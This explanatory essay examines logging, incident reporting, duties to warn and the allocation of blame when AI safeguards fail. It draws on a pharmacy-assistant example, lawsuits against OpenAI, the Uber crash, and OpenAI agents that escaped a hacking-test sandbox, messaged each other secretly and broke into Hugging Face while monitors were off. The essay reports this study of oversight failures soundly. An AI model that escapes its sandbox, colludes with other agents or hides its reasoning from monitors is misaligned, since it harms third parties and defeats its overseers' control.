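Human oversight needs the most adaptation. Chaturvedi and colleagues assume that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, but the pharmacy's assistant answers customers directly and its night agent can complete a refill before anyone reviews it. For agents, they suggest approval before the action, limits on how much an agent may do, and ways to interrupt and reverse its work. The chain's cap of 40 refills an hour is one such limit, and its stop command is a way to interrupt the agent.

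They also warn that overloaded reviewers start to approve everything as a formality, and they propose tracking how often reviewers overrule the system and how long they take. If the pharmacists approve every one of the agent's sedative refills for a month, the agent may be performing very well, or the pharmacists may have stopped reading the requests. The invented cases that the chain adds to its queue would help distinguish between the two.

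Nobody has yet tested the framework in a real deployment. Chaturvedi and colleagues call it a synthesis of the literature and acknowledge that no instruments exist for measuring some of what they want to evaluate, such as whether human review changes outputs. In their comparison with 14 other frameworks and papers, only theirs covers all seven criteria, but they chose the criteria and did the scoring themselves. The framework works as a checklist for finding gaps, but a completed table isn't evidence that the chain's assistant is safe.

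As a quick first test, they suggest taking known failures and asking which layer would have caught each one. For the father's accident, the table identifies the output filter. Its owner, the medication safety pharmacist, would have been the person to notice that the filter had no category for wrong doses, but might still have missed this. The table has no row for the quality of patient records, so it doesn't cover the merged records of the two Jan Kowalskis. The chain should add that row, with an owner who must approve every merge.

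## Keeping records and acting on warnings

When the father asks why the assistant told his daughter that three tablets were safe, someone at the pharmacy chain has to look it up. They need a record from that night to explain the answer, because the model, the filter and the system prompt may all have changed since, and asking the assistant the same question again would show only how it answers now.

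### What a log entry needs

Suppose a customer writes that she has "taken the whole strip", and the chain's new overdose filter flags her message. A useful record might look like this.

| What the chain records | Entry | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 4471, also sent to the host and the supplier | Which entries in the three companies' logs belong together |
| Versions | Model of 12 March, system prompt 31, filter 6.2 | Which system handled the message |
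| Categories checked | Overdose, self-harm, manipulation | What the filter wasn't looking for |
| Score and threshold | 0.62 against 0.50 | Whether the classifier or its setting decided the result |
| Action | Held the reply and sent an alert at 21:14 | Whether the software acted on the score |
| Human response | Duty pharmacist opened the alert at 21:33 and phoned at 21:36 | Where the time went |

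Nobody opened the alert for the first 19 of the 22 minutes before the call, so the chain should look at its staffing before it blames the filter. A single entry reading "handled, 21:36" would not have shown this delay.

The score is hard to interpret without the threshold. If a message scored 0.47 and passed, the classifier may have been poor, or someone may have raised the threshold from 0.45 the week before. The list of categories would show why the filter missed the father's wrong dose.

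The chain of checks has to log messages that pass, because a harmful message it misses produces no alert. It should record "not checked" separately from "passed", or an outage will look like a period without problems. It should also record the assistant's exact words, because a language model can answer the same question differently the next time.

Companies learn of many failures without any alert. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets safety laws in California and the EU, lists employees, users' complaints, regulators and the press among the ways OpenAI learns of incidents. The chain's staff must therefore be able to find a conversation from a customer's name and a rough date.

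### How long to keep it

Keeping logs conflicts with privacy. A pharmacy's log shows who takes antidepressants and who asked about an overdose. A thief or a court could obtain that log, and the only sure way to prevent this is not to keep one. Hospitals and law firms have similar reasons to want a supplier that keeps no logs.

Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 30 days, including traffic that reaches them through other companies' services. It promises not to use the data for training or for anything unrelated to safety, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Business customers who can't accept this have to use a less capable model.

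The company keeps the data because some attacks are visible only across many requests, and because the data helps it find false alarms. Both are good reasons to keep data for a while, but neither justifies 30 days in particular, which is a short time if someone later needs to explain a failure. If the father spends six weeks in hospital before he complains, the supplier's copy will probably be gone.

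The chain can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. It might delete the text of conversations after six months but keep versions, scores, thresholds and times for three years. When someone reports harm, staff should immediately pause deletion of that customer's records and ask the host and supplier to do the same. What remains after the text is deleted still needs protection, since an overdose flag beside a customer's name is medical information even without her message.

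### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to keep logs automatically. Both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer of such a system therefore couldn't rely on Anthropic's 30-day copy alone. An assistant that advises patients on doses could count as high-risk if regulators treat it as a medical device. Under the Act, the provider of a system is generally the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The chain could therefore be a provider even though it didn't train the model.

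The Act also requires reports of serious incidents. California (SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York (the RAISE Act) have passed reporting laws for developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 15 days after learning of a serious incident, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
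| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

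EU lawmakers postponed these high-risk duties in July 2026, so the dates are later than those in the original Act. For the large general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice defines "without undue delay" as 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

These deadlines are short compared with the time an investigation takes, so the EU allows an incomplete first report. Those in the chain should plan to send one, which they can do only if they can find out within a few days which model, filter and settings were in use.

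The laws also differ in which incidents they cover. In the EU, an incident can be serious if it leads to one person's death, even indirectly. California's much narrower definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, along with some cases of stolen weights, loss of control and models that deceive their developers. The father's accident would not meet this definition. OpenAI's framework uses similar figures for the risks it covers, although the company says its internal response plan is broader.

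These laws concern reports to authorities about incidents with AI systems. They generally do not require a company to warn anyone that a particular user may be about to hurt himself or somebody else, and only California's 24-hour rule comes close to requiring a warning. Two sets of lawsuits against OpenAI now raise the question of whether a company must do more than these laws require when its monitor flags a person.

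### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image Adam sent. It also alleges that the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

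The family says that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of these conversations, even though they routinely blocked requests for copyrighted text. The lawyers partly attribute this to a May 2024 rule that told the model to give users who discussed suicide space to feel heard, and never to "change or quit the conversation".

The last photograph Adam sent, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm. If that is right, a filter that judged each item separately failed at the most dangerous moment. The weekly count of flags would have been a better signal, because a rule that sent any account with ten flags in a week to a human reviewer would have triggered before he sent that photograph.

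OpenAI denies that it caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI also argued that his "misuse" of the product caused or contributed to the harm.

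Both sides' numbers could be accurate. The software might have flagged 377 messages while the model recommended a helpline 100 times. The dispute would then be about whether recommending a helpline was still adequate after the twentieth flag in a week. In a statement published the day the family sued and quoted in the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That weakens any argument that repeating the same response was enough.

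The lawyers' account of the scores doesn't name an employee who saw one, though, so the allegations leave open whether any employee knew about them. A score that software stores and nobody reads is different from a warning that a reviewer reads and dismisses, and a log of who opened each alert would show which happened.

As far as the public record shows, the court has not yet resolved any of this. Over the Raines' opposition, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, joined the case to 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a judge was assigned to the combined proceeding. Late that year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the families as learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

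### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the Canadian case, people at OpenAI had read the warning. In June 2025 the company flagged an account because its user had discussed violence against others, and banned it. It considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided the activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral. On 10 February 2026 the user killed her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five children and an education assistant at a school, before killing herself. OpenAI disclosed the ban after the attack, according to WTOP's *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026).

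According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province claims in its lawsuit that the reviewers judged the user a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but OpenAI's leaders refused because the case didn't meet a "higher threshold" for threats that were "credible and imminent". She kept using ChatGPT through a second account. The recommendation and the reasons for rejecting it are allegations, not official findings, but OpenAI has acknowledged that it flagged the user, banned her and decided not to refer her to the authorities.

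The decision not to call the police may have depended on the word "imminent". The attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer could have been right that it wasn't imminent and still have had good reason to worry. Police might have used those months to check whether she had access to guns. Whether they would have prevented the shooting is unknown, and the families would have to address that question even if they proved that OpenAI should have called.

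OpenAI has since committed to notifying authorities of credible threats, after the Canadian government demanded changes in February, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. If Engadget's wording is exact, a threat no longer has to be imminent to be reported. OpenAI also told WTOP that it had improved how it assesses and escalates possible violence and how it detects people who return after a ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April for not alerting the police.

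The victims' families began suing in US courts that month. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that witnesses to the shooting followed with 30 suits, announced around the start of September, and that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these suits because it had left mediation. The province announced its own suit on 21 September. It wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and a new school, and to make ChatGPT safer.

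The province also wants the chat logs. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company had given them only to the police, after the shooting. There are privacy reasons for not giving a dead user's conversations to anyone who asks, but withholding them means OpenAI's opponents have to argue about a decision without seeing the evidence behind it. A court can resolve this by ordering disclosure under restrictions. Customers and suppliers could also agree in their contracts on who gets the logs after a death.

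### Does knowledge create a duty?

Under American law, people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the best-known exception. A patient told his psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her.

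California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone if the therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to that person. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court reasoned that the relationship between therapist and patient was enough to create a duty to a third person, and that confidentiality had to give way when others were in danger.

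The argument for applying a therapist's duty to OpenAI is that the company had information nobody else had, trained people had assessed it, and a phone call would have taken little effort. By the province's account, OpenAI's reviewers had reached the conclusion that triggers that duty.

But the analogy is weaker than it looks. A therapist examines patients and has a professional standard to follow, while OpenAI knows most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users only through text. California's courts have also kept the exception narrow. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the state's Supreme Court found no duty to warn where a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and then did so. Tom's Hardware reports that the chats OpenAI flagged involved scenarios of gun violence, and mentions no named target. If there was none, *Thompson* is a serious obstacle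 to claims under California law, at least those based on a duty to warn the victims themselves.

The Raines can't easily rely on *Tarasoff* either, because Adam was a danger to himself. In *Bellah v. Greenspan* (1978), a California appeals court declined to require a psychiatrist to warn parents that their daughter might kill herself. The family's main claims instead treat ChatGPT as a defective product, and those claims don't depend on this kind of duty to warn.

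Under another rule, a person who has no duty to help but starts to do so must use reasonable care. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railway had chosen to post a watchman at a crossing. A traveller who knew of the practice took the watchman's absence as a sign that no train was coming, and a train hit the vehicle the traveller was in. The court held the railway responsible.

On this view, OpenAI took on a duty of care when it began screening chats for violence and paying people to review them. But starting to help is usually not enough. Under the usual American rule, an injured third party must also show that the careless help increased the danger, that the helper had taken over a duty someone else owed to the victim, or that somebody relied on the protection. The people of Tumbler Ridge probably didn't know that OpenAI reviewed chats, so they could hardly have relied on it. The families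 could argue that the ban increased the danger by moving her to an account nobody was watching, but they would need evidence that the first account would have been watched more closely.

Reliance is easier to show when a company advertises an alert. Parents who turn on notifications for their son's account may check on him less often. If the company then carelessly fails to send one, the parents are in much the same position as the traveller at the crossing.

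In a similar case, a woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. In September 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, saying that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to say it could not have known about Tumbler Ridge, where employees had discussed calling the police.

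### Reasons for caution

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate monitor flags mostly harmless people, as the calculation for the pharmacy's alarms showed. Novelists write about shootings, and angry people say things they don't mean. If companies sent every flag to the police, officers would have little time for the real threats. This is a strong argument against automatic referrals, but it is weaker for cases that trained reviewers have read and judged credible. Review is meant to remove the false alarms, and a company that ignores the result gets little benefit from paying for it.

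Needless police contact can do serious harm. Officers at the door may frighten someone already in crisis, and some of these visits end in injury or death. People with an abusive partner or uncertain immigration status have further reasons to fear a visit. A threat to oneself, unlike a threat to others, therefore usually calls for contacting a crisis line or a relative first.

Privacy also matters in practice, because a customer who has taken too many tablets may not tell the assistant if she thinks it reports people, and then nobody can help her. Therapists made the same objection in *Tarasoff*, and the majority accepted the risk because it thought the threat to life outweighed it. A company can limit the damage by telling users clearly in advance what it passes on, and to whom. British Columbia points out that OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed it to share data with authorities to protect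 the public. In June 2025, then, the policy allowed OpenAI to call the authorities but did not require it to.

People who design monitors worry that if companies are liable for what they find, they will look less or delete their logs sooner. American law on child sexual abuse images has this weakness, because online services must report such material once they know of it but don't have to search for it. A rule based on what a careful operator should have known, like the standard for therapists, reduces the incentive because companies can't then use ignorance as a defence. Legislators could also require a basic level of monitoring and protect companies from liability for reports made in good faith.

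A duty with several levels answers most of these objections. After an automated flag, the company would only have to offer help in the conversation and, if flags accumulate, have a person read it. If a trained reviewer finds a credible risk of serious violence, the company would have to take a reasonable protective step, which need not be a call to the police, and write down its reasons. This is a proposal for what the law should require, as no American court has yet imposed such a duty on a chatbot company.

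### Rules adopted since

Companies have mostly extended notifications to people other than the police. OpenAI has announced that adult users can choose someone for it to notify when the user may need support, and parents who use its parental controls get safety notifications about their teenagers. Someone has to set up both features in advance, so a teenager who opens an account alone may have no one on record to notify.

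LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a lawsuit from October 2026. The family alleges that on 30 March the boy asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that it didn't notify his parents or the authorities in the 23 days before he died. It is unclear from the report whether the family had set up parental controls. If they hadn't, OpenAI would have needed another way to reach them, and collecting every teenager's family contacts would create a privacy problem.

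Legislators have concentrated on self-harm. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", meaning those that can sustain something like a personal relationship. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made. Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Neither law requires an operator to tell parents or the police about a particular user.

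SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, which probably includes the pharmacy's assistant. The chain still has to decide what its pharmacists do when a message suggests that someone is in danger, and it should do so in advance. It could have the pharmacist on duty phone any customer who may have taken an overdose, and call an ambulance if the customer doesn't answer or is too ill to talk. For a threat to another person, the pharmacist could consult a named manager who is available at any hour, and either of them could call the police. Whoever decides should record the time and the reason, even if they decide to do nothing.

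## Investigating a failure and deciding who was responsible

A record of the night the daughter asked about three tablets lets the pharmacy chain explain the assistant's answer. An investigator can also use it to trace each safeguard from the decision to adopt it to the moment when someone should have stepped in. Asking five questions in order helps to find the decision that went wrong.

| Question | If the answer is no, examine | Whom to ask at the pharmacy |
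|---|---|---|
| Was there a safeguard for this harm? | The choice of harms to guard against | The medication safety pharmacist, who owns the filters |
| Was it switched on here? | Where it runs, and who allowed exceptions | The product manager, and whoever last changed the settings |
| Did it detect the event? | How people built, tested and tuned it | The filter supplier, and the chief pharmacist, who signed the threshold |
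| Did the alert reach someone able to act? | Who receives alerts and what they may stop | The pharmacy operations manager |
| Did they act in time? | The response, and the staffing behind it | The pharmacist on duty, and the manager who planned the shift |

The filter had no category for wrong doses, so the investigator should begin with the medication safety pharmacist. The pharmacist on duty never received an alert to respond to. The investigator should still work out how the later steps would have gone. If alerts that night went unread for an hour, an alert about the dose would have been read too late even if the filter had included the category.

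The chain should ask the questions separately for each safeguard, because one may have been missing while another gave a warning that nobody read. A "no" doesn't prove that anyone was at fault. If an engineer turned off a filter for ten minutes to repair it, with the chief pharmacist's approval and a reduced service running, that may have been the right decision even if it turned out badly.

### The Hugging Face incident

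In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and data. OpenAI already had safeguards against much of this. The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, and the company had monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Its commercial products also used classifiers and the action reviewer Auto-Review.

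Most of these safeguards were off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the misalignment monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Neither did the classifiers or Auto-Review. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the classifiers, since they block hacking and the company wanted to measure how well its models could hack. But that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts staff, because it wouldn't have lowered the scores. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research. Investigators therefore need to examine the decision about which activities to monitor, which someone made, or failed to make, well before July.

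A separate security tool was running, and OpenAI had several warnings.

| Date | Warning | What followed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't know how significant this was | The warning didn't reach the right people |
| 27 June | The security tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop | Staff had the warning but let the test continue |
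| 5 July | An alert came after the agents had overloaded an internal service | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July | Staff repaired the service without dealing with the agents' behaviour |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to the break-in the next day | Detection came six days after the main intrusion |

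Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing some signs and failing to act on others, which are different failures. Employees had noticed the behaviour in late May, so a better detector would not have helped unless the information also reached the people who could stop it.

On 27 June, the alert reached people who understood where it came from. The staff on call had worked out that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Strange network activity may have looked like part of a hacking test, and it would be unfair to judge the staff by what everyone learned in July. But agents in separate tests weren't supposed to communicate. An investigator would want to know whether the staff misjudged the situation or were following a rule that let a test run unless someone could show it was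 dangerous.

Staff responded quickly on 5 July, taking the service offline that day and telling its maker about the security flaw the next. But they treated the event mainly as a compromised server, and the agents that had compromised it were soon running again. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents were back on the public internet. Whoever approved the restart is the person to question, most usefully about what the June investigators had told them.

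Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

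OpenAI published two accounts on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the shorter post, it wrote that they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI comes much closer to taking responsibility, because it admits that it fell short of a standard, not just that an earlier response was possible.

In June, OpenAI staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also defining who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. These changes are sensible responses to the failures of 27 June and 7 July, and they suggest that OpenAI does not see those failures as just one employee's mistake.

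The main independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is narrower. It is based on six days the three spent at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research. They took no payment, and they report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. However, the investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's response or planned repairs. Nearly everything public about who received which warning therefore comes from OpenAI.

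The five questions also don't explain why the agents behaved as they did. One cause was the test. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Training also contributed, because OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded the models involved for probing the systems around them when a task couldn't be done in the intended way. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such causes as well as which safeguards were active, and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

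### What OpenAI's replay can show

In October, OpenAI ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. If the new monitors had been running in July, staff would probably have had more than a day to stop the attack.

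But the replay is much weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI already knew what to look for. When it searched old transcripts after the attack, it improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. If the monitors in the replay included those improvements, they had an advantage they wouldn't have against unfamiliar behaviour. The July agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. Diario TI reports OpenAI's view that newer models, including Astra, have more control over what their written reasoning reveals, so that reasoning may give a monitor less evidence.

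The result also depends on the starting point. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the public internet just after midnight on 8 July, and Hugging Face's systems first returned confidential data to them at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after the agents reached the internet would have come about 76 hours before the breach, so OpenAI's figure of more than 30 hours probably counts from a later escape. That would be defensible, but OpenAI chose the starting point, the recording and the monitors, and also announced the result.

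A replay also cannot show whether anyone would have acted on an alert. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and people investigated it, but the test continued. In the September escape, staff opened the alert within minutes but took two and a half hours to stop the run.

Outside researchers from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring only as it stood on 21 July. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a summary, and OpenAI could remove sensitive details without the researchers being free to disclose that it had. The researchers had not checked the repairs themselves. METR first repeated OpenAI's statement that all the weaknesses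 were fixed, then corrected this on 29 October because one repair was still under way.

In a better test, outsiders would pick recordings that OpenAI's engineers had never seen, mix them with a large amount of ordinary agent work, and count both the misses and the false alarms. An unannounced drill with a harmless staged alert at 3 a.m. would show whether the person on call stops the run.

### Tests run by a contractor

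OpenAI controlled the model, the test and the monitoring. Responsibility is harder to trace when a developer hires another firm to run its tests. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed misconfigured tests of their models, and some of these involved Irregular, a company that AI developers hire for security testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests Anthropic disclosed in July went back to April.

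"Misconfigured" describes a fault in the set-up without identifying who should have prevented it. Suppose a developer supplies a model with its safeguards turned off, and a contractor builds the closed network in which the model will practise hacking. The contractor forgets to close one connection to the internet. Both companies planned to have a barrier, but it isn't working when the test begins.

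The contractor made the mistake, but the developer also had a duty to check, because it knew how capable the model was and had chosen to remove the other protections. The developer may have relied on the contractor to close the network, while the contractor relied on the developer's monitors to catch a model that got out. If so, each had a plausible reason not to check. Both can still be fully responsible, because blame doesn't have to be divided between them the way damages do.

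Problems are also harder to detect when neither company sees everything. The contractor can see which addresses the model contacts but may not know why. The developer can read the model's reasoning but may not know which addresses belong to the exercise, so an attack on a real company could look exactly like an attack on a practice target. If the contractor notices a problem, its warning still has to reach someone who can cut off the model.

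The two companies can settle most of this before the test. The contractor could give the developer a list of every address in the exercise, and the software could block and report attempts to reach any other address. Just before each run, the developer could test that an outside website can't be reached from inside the test network. Either company should be able to stop the run without the other's consent. If the contractor discovers a mistake, it should tell all its clients, because it may have used the same set-up for each.

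The pharmacy chain has a similar arrangement with its filter supplier. If the supplier forgets to turn on the overdose category after an update, the supplier has made an error, but the chain should have sent a test message certain to trigger that category.

### Why responsibility gets lost

Several people made decisions that allowed OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI decided on the attack. Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to what a government does, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to look at each person's contribution and ask whether that person had a good excuse, such as not knowing. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because that ignores what the person knew and could control.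 He also rejected holding the whole organisation responsible, because that doesn't distinguish an official who objected from one who pressed ahead.

Ignorance is a good excuse only if the person couldn't reasonably have found out. The leaders who handled the alert of 5 July hadn't grasped that the agents were communicating, but other OpenAI employees had noticed this in May and June. So the leaders may have a fair excuse for the restart. Whoever designed the company's reporting procedures has more to explain, although in some cases the same person will have designed the procedures and made the decision.

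Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and added three other obstacles. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while denying liability for it. Her point about bugs applies to the misconfigured tests. All complex software has faults, but that doesn't excuse a fault that an ordinary check would have found. She also wanted to separate the duty to answer for a harm from the duty to pay for it, so that an insurance payment wouldn't end the search for an explanation.

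In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias notes that we normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns can acquire behaviour that its makers didn't put there and its operators can't foresee. He argues that in such cases nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

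This argument had some force in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another. OpenAI hadn't told them to do so and says it didn't expect it. By 5 July the argument was much weaker, since employees had already seen agents communicate, reach the internet and take over an internal service. They only had to recognise that the existing barriers had failed and keep the tests off until they understood why, which didn't require predicting the next attack in detail. Matthias is concerned with control over the machine's behaviour, but people can lack that and still control where the machine runs, what it can reach and who is watching.

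*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how an AI product often depends on services from several firms, each of which can see only part of the supply chain. It calls the limit of a firm's view the "accountability horizon". The pharmacy chain, for instance, knows its filter supplier but may not know who labelled the supplier's training data or which company's model the filter uses. A small customer also has little power to make a large provider disclose such information.

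This adds to the older idea of many hands, because a director can order every employee inside one company to hand over records, but the pharmacy chain can't give that order to its cloud host. It can ask for the right to certain records in the contract and avoid suppliers who refuse. If no supplier agrees, the chain should at least know which of the five questions it won't be able to answer after an accident.

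### The Uber crash and the moral crumple zone

Blame sometimes settles too quickly on one person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. This tends to happen to the person closest to the accident, even if they had little control over the system. Elish first presented the idea in 2016, and a death two years later offers a good test of it.

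On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its findings are enough to answer all five questions.

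Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and the braking prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and didn't detect in time that she was crossing the car's path. When it did detect an emergency, it began a one-second delay, which Uber had added to keep the car from braking hard in response to the software's many false alarms. The driver heard a warning 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late for her to react.

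Uber's driver might have acted without the warning if she had been watching the road. The investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone during the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They named her distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising drivers weakly and failing to address people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one.

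Only the driver was prosecuted. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea helps explain why Vasquez's failure counted for so much more in court than the decisions to disable the braking, delay the response and leave her alone in the car. Her mistake was easy to see on video and took place seconds before the death. Several people made Uber's decisions over months, and each decision had an engineering or commercial reason. The idea doesn't show that Vasquez was blameless, since she had one main duty and neglected it.

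The case is an imperfect example because Uber also faced some consequences. It suspended its road tests and settled with members of Herzberg's family, and the investigators severely criticized it. But no one else at the company faced a penalty like the driver's.

The pharmacy could easily put its own staff in the same position. Suppose the night agent proposes 900 refills and a pharmacist must approve all of them in an hour. If one is for the wrong Jan Kowalski, the log will show the pharmacist's name and when she clicked "approve". Her click was the last human decision before the accident, but at four seconds per refill she could not have checked anything. The manager who set that pace is more responsible than she is. If she had only 30 refills to approve and a clear warning about the merged record, she would probably be more responsible than the manager.

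OpenAI's on-call staff were in a similar position on 27 June. An account focused on their advice would overlook the decision not to run the monitors and the lack of a clear rule for stopping a test. OpenAI doesn't blame them by name in its report, and its fixes focus on procedures.

### Could better planning have closed the gaps?

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argues that complex technology need not leave a gap in responsibility, because people decide how to distribute responsibility for a machine. In her view, if nobody is responsible for a learning system, it is because people chose to use it without making anyone responsible.

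Most of the failures described above support her view. Even without a better theory of machine learning, someone could have been responsible for running OpenAI's monitors on every test, for passing on what a team saw in May, and for deciding whether the tests could restart. A contractor and its client could likewise have agreed on who would check the network.

But assigning a role isn't enough if the person can't perform it. Uber had given its safety driver a clear role, which made it easy to blame her. It had also given her a dull task that people do badly, and had rarely checked how she did it. For each role in its responsibility table, the pharmacy chain should therefore check that the person has the information, authority and time to perform it, because otherwise the role mainly determines whom the chain will blame.

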